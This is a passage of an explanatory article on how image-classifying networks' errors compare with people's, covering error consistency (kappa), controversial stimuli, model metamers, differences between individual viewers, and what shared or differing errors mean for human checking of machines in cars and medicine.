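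The rule makes it hard to blame the network unfairly, since getting a picture wrong when nobody doubts the label is a mistake by any reasonable standard. But it omits much of what a safety engineer worries about. The object must fill at least half the picture, with no part hidden or cut off, which excludes a pedestrian at 50 metres, half hidden by a parked van. The option to abstain is more useful in practice, because a car can slow down when its network abstains.

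Even a small human check can be useful. For *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), six people labelled pictures that the researchers had covered with geometric patterns, using 25 pictures at each level of difficulty. Their average accuracy was above 93% at every level, while some of the networks did much worse. The sample is small, but it is enough to establish that most of the pictures were still valid. Testers could run a check like this before publishing a benchmark, rather than discovering the invalid pictures years later.

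### Which label suits which job

Most physical safety depends on the original label. A pedestrian is in danger whether or not anyone can recognise them in the camera's picture.

| Job | Right answer |
|---|---|
| Braking for a pedestrian | Who or what is on the road |
| Diagnosing cancer from a scan | The patient's condition |
| Unlocking a phone by face | Who is holding it |
| Keeping violent pictures from children | What a child would see |
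| Describing a picture to a blind person | What sighted people see |

In the first three jobs, people can be wrong and a machine can do better. Sometimes the picture doesn't contain enough information for anyone to get the right answer, as with the mammograms from which Zhou and colleagues removed every sign of a tumour. A tester who excluded such pictures as invalid would exclude patients who have cancer. A better classifier may not be enough for those patients.

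For the last two jobs, the right label is the one viewers give, regardless of how the picture was made. If somebody alters a harmless photograph until children see a violent scene, a filter that still recognises the harmless original has failed. No filter can be more accurate than people's collective judgement on these jobs, though it can be more consistent than a single tired moderator. The checker-shadow figure requires the same choice, between the printed shade of the squares and the shade people see.

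The original label also depends on when the alteration happens. If an attacker changes the picture file after the camera has recorded a 30 km/h sign, the sign by the road still reads 30. If the attacker repaints the sign itself to read 50, the camera will record a 50 and drivers will correctly read it as 50, but the legal limit will still be 30. In that case, the answer the car needs is in the road authority's records, not in what people see or what was in front of the camera.

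A tester comparing a network with people should start with pictures whose original label matches the one viewers give. A network that gets these wrong makes an error most people wouldn't. A tester estimating danger on the road should also include the pictures on which the labels differ and report those results separately, because neither the car nor its driver would brake for a pedestrian whom an attack had hidden from both.

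## Do equal robustness scores mean the same mistakes?

A network and a person can have equal robustness scores but make very different mistakes. If each misreads 10% of road signs, they may misread the same signs or entirely different ones. The overlap matters to anyone who relies on the person to catch the network's mistakes.

### Counting shared errors

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, measured this overlap with Cohen's kappa, a statistic that social scientists use to compare people's answers. They call the result error consistency. Both observers classify the same pictures, and each answer counts only as right or wrong. Write c_obs for the share of pictures that both get right or both get wrong. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂ and their errors are unrelated, we would expect this share to be

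c_exp = p₁ × p₂ + (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂).

Error consistency is then

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

It is 1 if the two observers get exactly the same pictures wrong, 0 if their errors overlap only as much as chance predicts, and negative if they overlap less than that.

Suppose two observers each get 90 of 100 pictures right, and no picture fools both. They are both right on 80 pictures, so c_obs is 0.80. Chance predicts 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, which gives

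κ = (0.80 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ −0.11.

Matching on 80% of pictures sounds like close agreement, but two unrelated observers would match slightly more often.

| Errors in common, out of 10 each | Pictures on which they match | κ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | −0.11 |
| 1 | 82 | 0 |
| 5 | 90 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 100 | 1 |

When two observers are equally accurate, a κ of 0.44 is what we would get if one copied the other on 44% of the pictures and answered independently on the rest. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) derives this interpretation.

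The measure ignores what the wrong answers were, as *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (2021) points out. If one observer calls a cat a dog and the other calls it a truck, the measure counts them as consistent.

κ also can't be high when the two accuracies are far apart. Suppose people get 72% of pictures right and a machine gets 95%, and every picture that fools the machine also fools people. They match on 77% of pictures, and chance predicts 69.8%, so κ is only 0.24. Someone who saw only that number might conclude that the machine makes strange mistakes, when in fact it makes none that people don't.

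### Better scores, different errors

In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues compared people with 16 standard networks. On line drawings, and on pictures that combined one object's shape with another's texture, the networks' errors overlapped with people's barely more than chance predicts. The networks' errors were much more like one another's, and two networks had more errors in common than two people did.

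A year later, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) reported a larger comparison in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*. They tested 52 networks and 90 people on 17 sets of altered pictures, collecting 85,120 human answers. The best networks matched or beat people's accuracy on most of the sets. But on 12 of the 17 sets, the networks that coped better with the alterations did not make more human-like errors.

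On the other five sets, which included sketches, silhouettes and blurred photographs, the networks' errors did become more human-like as their accuracy rose. People were more accurate on those five, so part of the change may reflect the networks' accuracy approaching people's, which raises the maximum possible κ. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* likewise attributes some of the low consistency in earlier comparisons to large differences in accuracy.

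Most of the 52 networks made similar errors, whatever their design or training method. Geirhos and colleagues suspect that networks trained on the same pictures learn the same shortcuts. They report that two very different networks trained on the same data agree more than two networks of the same design trained on very different data. A company that wants the cars in its fleet to make different errors should therefore probably vary the networks' training data as well as their design.

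Newer networks score higher, but their errors are not clearly more human-like. On LAION-C, the best network beat the best human observers on average, yet Li and colleagues found that error consistency between people and networks ranged from 0 to 0.4, much as in 2021. They conclude that the networks reach these scores with strategies that people don't use.

These figures are noisy. Klein and colleagues recalculated the 2021 results with confidence intervals and found that the gap between people and networks is real, but that each network's interval overlapped with its neighbours' in the ranking. They recommend at least 1,000 trials per observer. With 400 trials, the interval is about 0.2 wide, roughly the size of the gap between people and machines in the 2021 study. A manufacturer would need a lot of human data to prove that its network's mistakes are more like a person's than a rival network's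 are.

### More human-like errors from a blurred picture

The highest error consistency so far on the 2021 pictures came from removing fine detail from a network's input. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) reported this in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*. Imagen, an image generator that can also classify pictures, made more human-like errors than ordinary classifiers, and other researchers had suggested that this was because it had learned to generate pictures. But Imagen also shrinks each picture to 64 pixels square, which removes fine detail. Wolff and colleagues shrank pictures in the same way for OpenCLIP, an ordinary classifier, and also tried blurring them, without retraining the network.

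| Viewer | Error consistency with people | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Other people | 0.43 | 72% |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 71% |
| OpenCLIP | 0.28 | 78% |
| OpenCLIP, shrunken pictures | 0.35 | 75% |
| OpenCLIP, blurred pictures | 0.37 | 72% |
| OpenCLIP, filter fitted to people's answers | 0.38 | 73% |

(The last figure may be slightly too high, because the researchers fitted and tested the filter on the same pictures.)

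Blurring closed more than half of the gap between OpenCLIP and people. The best amount of blur leaves roughly the detail that people can pick up in a fifth of a second, which is how long they saw each picture. So a good part of the difference in errors came from the network using detail that people didn't have time to see. Removing that detail lowered the network's accuracy by six points.

Wolff and colleagues also calculated that no classifier could reach a κ above 0.67 with these people on these pictures, and that reaching 0.67 would require getting a third of the pictures wrong. As accuracy approaches 100%, κ approaches 0 because there are hardly any errors to share. A standard therefore can't require a machine to be nearly perfect and also to have high error consistency with people, and an engineer who blurred a car's camera to raise κ would make the car worse.

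We can also compare errors by looking at which wrong answers were given. Caglar, Mediano and Lin (2026), in *Same Compression Principle, Different Geometry*, recorded how often people and 18 networks mistook each class for each other class under 12 kinds of distortion. From these confusions they estimated how much information each observer needs to reduce its errors, and how abruptly that requirement changes. CLIP's accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from people's, but its curve relating information to error was steeper and bent more sharply, which the researchers call brittle. A brittle system stays accurate up to some level of distortion and then fails quickly, so a person supervising it in thickening fog might get little warning. The bend for vision transformers, however, was about as gentle as for people.

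### Pictures that divide robust networks

None of these comparisons used pictures chosen to expose disagreement. Reznik and colleagues built such pictures, called controversial stimuli, which two networks classify differently with high confidence. They used four networks, all adversarially trained to resist changes of 4/255.

They generated the pictures with BigGAN, a network that turns a list of numbers into a realistic-looking image. For each picture x they picked two networks and two classes, A and B, and searched for the numbers that minimised

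−log P₁(A | x) − log P₂(B | x).

P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities that the two networks give to their assigned classes. The total gets close to zero only if both probabilities are close to 1, for example when one network classifies a picture as a lion and the other classifies the same picture as a race car. The search tried 22 candidates per round, moved towards the best ones, and did not need the networks' gradients. With six pairs of networks, 56 ordered pairs of classes and three pictures for each combination, there were 1,008 pictures.

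Sixty people then judged 168 pictures each, choosing between the two classes with no time limit. Ten people saw each picture. Each network's answers matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on the pictures aimed at that network. A person's choice matched the majority answer of the other nine viewers 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. Even when all ten viewers gave the same answer, the networks' answers matched it only about half the time.

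The two networks compared on each picture always disagreed, and the viewer had to pick one of their two answers, so every choice agreed with exactly one network. Agreement therefore had to average 50% across the four networks, whatever people chose, but individual networks could have scored higher or lower. When Reznik and colleagues simulated viewers whose choices followed one network's probabilities, that network agreed with them 85.5% to 87.9% of the time. With real viewers, no network came close to this, so none of the four classifies these pictures as people do.

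Pictures aimed at a network are also a harsh test of it, for the same reason that a white-box attack is. The search targets pictures on which the network disagrees most with another classifier, so the result shows how badly the network can disagree with people rather than how often it does. On pictures aimed at the other three networks, each of the four networks agreed with people 64.6% to 72.0% of the time.

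The comparison with 17 further robust networks is fairer, because the researchers hadn't used them to make or select any pictures.

| Pair of observers | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| Two people | 81.3% |
| One of the 17 networks and one person | 67.3% |
| Two of the 17 networks | 67.2% |

The 14-point gap is probably larger than it would be on ordinary photographs, because robust networks had already disagreed about these pictures. But it is too large for disagreement among people to explain.

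Among the 17 networks, those with better robustness scores did not agree with people more. Size and ordinary accuracy made no detectable difference either. With so few networks, the study could have missed a moderate link, but it found no sign of the strong link a regulator would need to use a robustness score as evidence of human-like judgement. Reznik and colleagues explain that adversarial training controls a network's answers only very close to its training pictures. The study's test pictures lie further away, so a network can disagree with people about them even if its robustness score is accurate.

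The only right answer available in this experiment is what viewers see, because the images weren't photographs of real lions or race cars. The results therefore measure differences between the networks' answers and people's, and can't show that the networks misidentified real objects.

People also had an advantage, because no one had searched for pictures that would make a particular viewer disagree with everyone else. Reznik and colleagues acknowledge that such a search is hard to do in an experiment, and that each person may have their own hidden weaknesses. If so, a picture aimed at one viewer might reduce that viewer's agreement with the others just as sharply.

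### Pictures that only the network recognises

A robustness test detects answers that change when they should stay the same. A network can also err by keeping its answer when the picture has changed beyond recognition, as with the altered digits of Tramèr and colleagues. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) developed a general way to find such cases.

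Researchers make a model metamer of a photograph by starting with random noise and adjusting its pixels until the activity at one stage of a network almost matches the activity the photograph produces there. Each stage of the network receives only what earlier stages pass on, so the later stages almost match too. If the photograph shows a dog, the network also labels the metamer a dog. If the network ignored only the differences that people ignore when they name an object, people should also see a dog.

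People mostly recognise metamers matched at a network's early stages. But for all ten standard image networks in the first tests, recognition fell as the researchers matched later stages. At the last stages, many of the pictures looked like noise, and people choosing among 16 classes did little better than guessing. People also couldn't understand metamers matched at later stages of two networks trained to recognise spoken words.

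The networks had therefore learned invariances that people lack: they treated some pictures as equivalent even though those pictures look completely different to a person. Changes to training and design made the metamers easier to recognise, but in every network tested, those from late layers remained much harder to recognise than natural pictures. A network's resistance to attacks didn't fully predict how recognisable its metamers were, so an attack test can't substitute for a metamer test.

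Adversarial training seems to help less with whole objects than with pixels. In *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025) searched for pictures that differed as much as possible at a chosen stage of ResNet-50 while strongly activating the same output. When they maximised the difference in pixels, people recognised the adversarially trained network's pictures better than the standard network's. When they maximised it at deep stages, the adversarially trained network's pictures became less recognisable and the standard network's became more recognisable, so the gap shrank.

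Many of a network's invariances seem to be specific to that network. Feather and colleagues found that other networks also failed to recognise most of the metamers that people couldn't recognise. In *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) generated metamers that matched several convolutional networks at once. These were more recognisable, although the researchers tested this on other networks instead of people. Joint metamers for robust transformers looked natural, but other networks still often misclassified them.

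A second network could therefore help guard against metamers, even though it may share the first network's errors on distorted photographs. Without one, someone might display a pattern that looks like static to passers-by but that one model of car classifies as a stop sign. Whether this would work on a road is unknown, because the network in these experiments received the whole computed picture directly, not through a camera.

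### Which person is the standard?

Two people in Reznik and colleagues' experiment disagreed on nearly one picture in five, so people don't all see the same thing. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, studied such differences by generating handwritten digits that lay on the boundary between two classes for a network, or that two networks classified differently. They collected 116,715 answers from 246 people. People gave conflicting answers for more than half of the 19,943 images. For example, some might read a digit as a 3 and others as a 5.

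Some of the differences between people's answers are stable enough for a network to learn, so carelessness doesn't explain all of them. The researchers tuned one set of networks to predict the group's answers and another to predict each individual's. The individual networks predicted their own person's answers about 5% more accurately than the group networks did, and individual tuning helped for 241 of the 246 people.

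Wei and colleagues then used the networks tuned to two particular people to generate digits that those two should read differently. The two people disagreed in the intended way more often than chance would explain. This is a step towards targeting a picture at an individual, which Reznik and colleagues describe as difficult. But the digits were ambiguous, so neither person was fooled in the way a network is when it misreads a clear stop sign.

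For a safety standard, the choice of person changes the pass mark. Suppose 70% of people read a digit as a 3 and 30% as a 5. Two people picked at random agree with probability

0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58,

but a machine that always answers "3" agrees with 70% of people. It matches people better than they match one another. In Reznik and colleagues' data, the corresponding figures are 81.3% between two individuals and about 86% between an individual and the majority of the others. A requirement that a machine agree with people "as well as people do" could mean either number, so a regulator would have to specify which.

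Matching one person is too weak a requirement. A company could tune its network to match someone who reads many digits differently from most people, and truthfully report human-like performance. Testing against a group prevents this and also identifies the pictures on which nearly everyone agrees, where a different answer from a machine is hardest to justify.

### When a person checks the machine

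As with a radiologist's second reader, different mistakes are an advantage if a person checks the machine's answers. Suppose both get a share q of pictures wrong. The share that both get wrong, so that the error slips past the checker, is

q² + κ × q × (1 − q).

With q = 10%, the results for 1,000 pictures are as follows.

| κ | Errors that slip past the checker | Pictures that only one gets wrong |
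|---|---|---|
| −0.11 (no shared errors) | 0 | 200 |
| 0 (unrelated errors) | 10 | 180 |
| 0.28 (OpenCLIP) | 35 | 130 |
| 0.37 (OpenCLIP with blur) | 43 | 113 |
| 0.43 (a second person) | 49 | 103 |
| 1 (identical errors) | 100 | 0 |

The table is only an illustration, because its κ values come from difficult pictures on which people made many more errors. Still, it suggests that if OpenCLIP's pictures were blurred to make its errors more human-like, a human checker would miss about eight more errors per thousand, even if OpenCLIP's accuracy stayed the same. It also suggests that a machine can be a better partner for a radiologist than a second radiologist with the same error rate.

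A second network may be a worse checker than a person, because networks trained on similar data tend to share errors. Klein and colleagues cite Goel and colleagues' paper on language models, *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight*.

The last column of the table shows the drawback of people and machines making different mistakes. Someone has to work out who is right each time they disagree, and they disagree more often when their errors overlap less. A hospital can usually manage this, at least if the radiologist looks at the scan before seeing the machine's answer. A driverless taxi has no driver to disagree with the machine, and in a car that does have a supervising driver, that person may have only a second to react.

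Shared mistakes have an advantage where no one is checking, because people can foresee them. A road authority knows that drivers miss signs behind branches, so it trims the branches, and other drivers expect hesitation at a confusing junction. People don't prepare for mistakes that no person would make. The programmers who built superhuman Go programs had no reason to test them against a trick that an amateur can stop. An attacker who finds a picture that fools only the machine can also use it in public without bystanders noticing.

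But shared mistakes are especially dangerous when a driver is the camera's backup, as the pilot was for the runway-sign camera. If glare blinds both the camera and the driver, the car needs another kind of sensor. Making the camera's errors more human-like would make these shared failures more common.

Neither kind of mistake is better in every job, and the number of mistakes usually matters more than the kind. A car that makes two strange errors a year may well be safer than one that makes 50 familiar ones. But a tester can easily report more than the score, and the most useful addition is probably a list of the pictures that the machine got wrong and nearly every person got right. An engineer should examine those pictures first. The list would be empty for the machine with 95% accuracy and a κ of 0.24, but it could contain every error made by another machine with the same accuracy.
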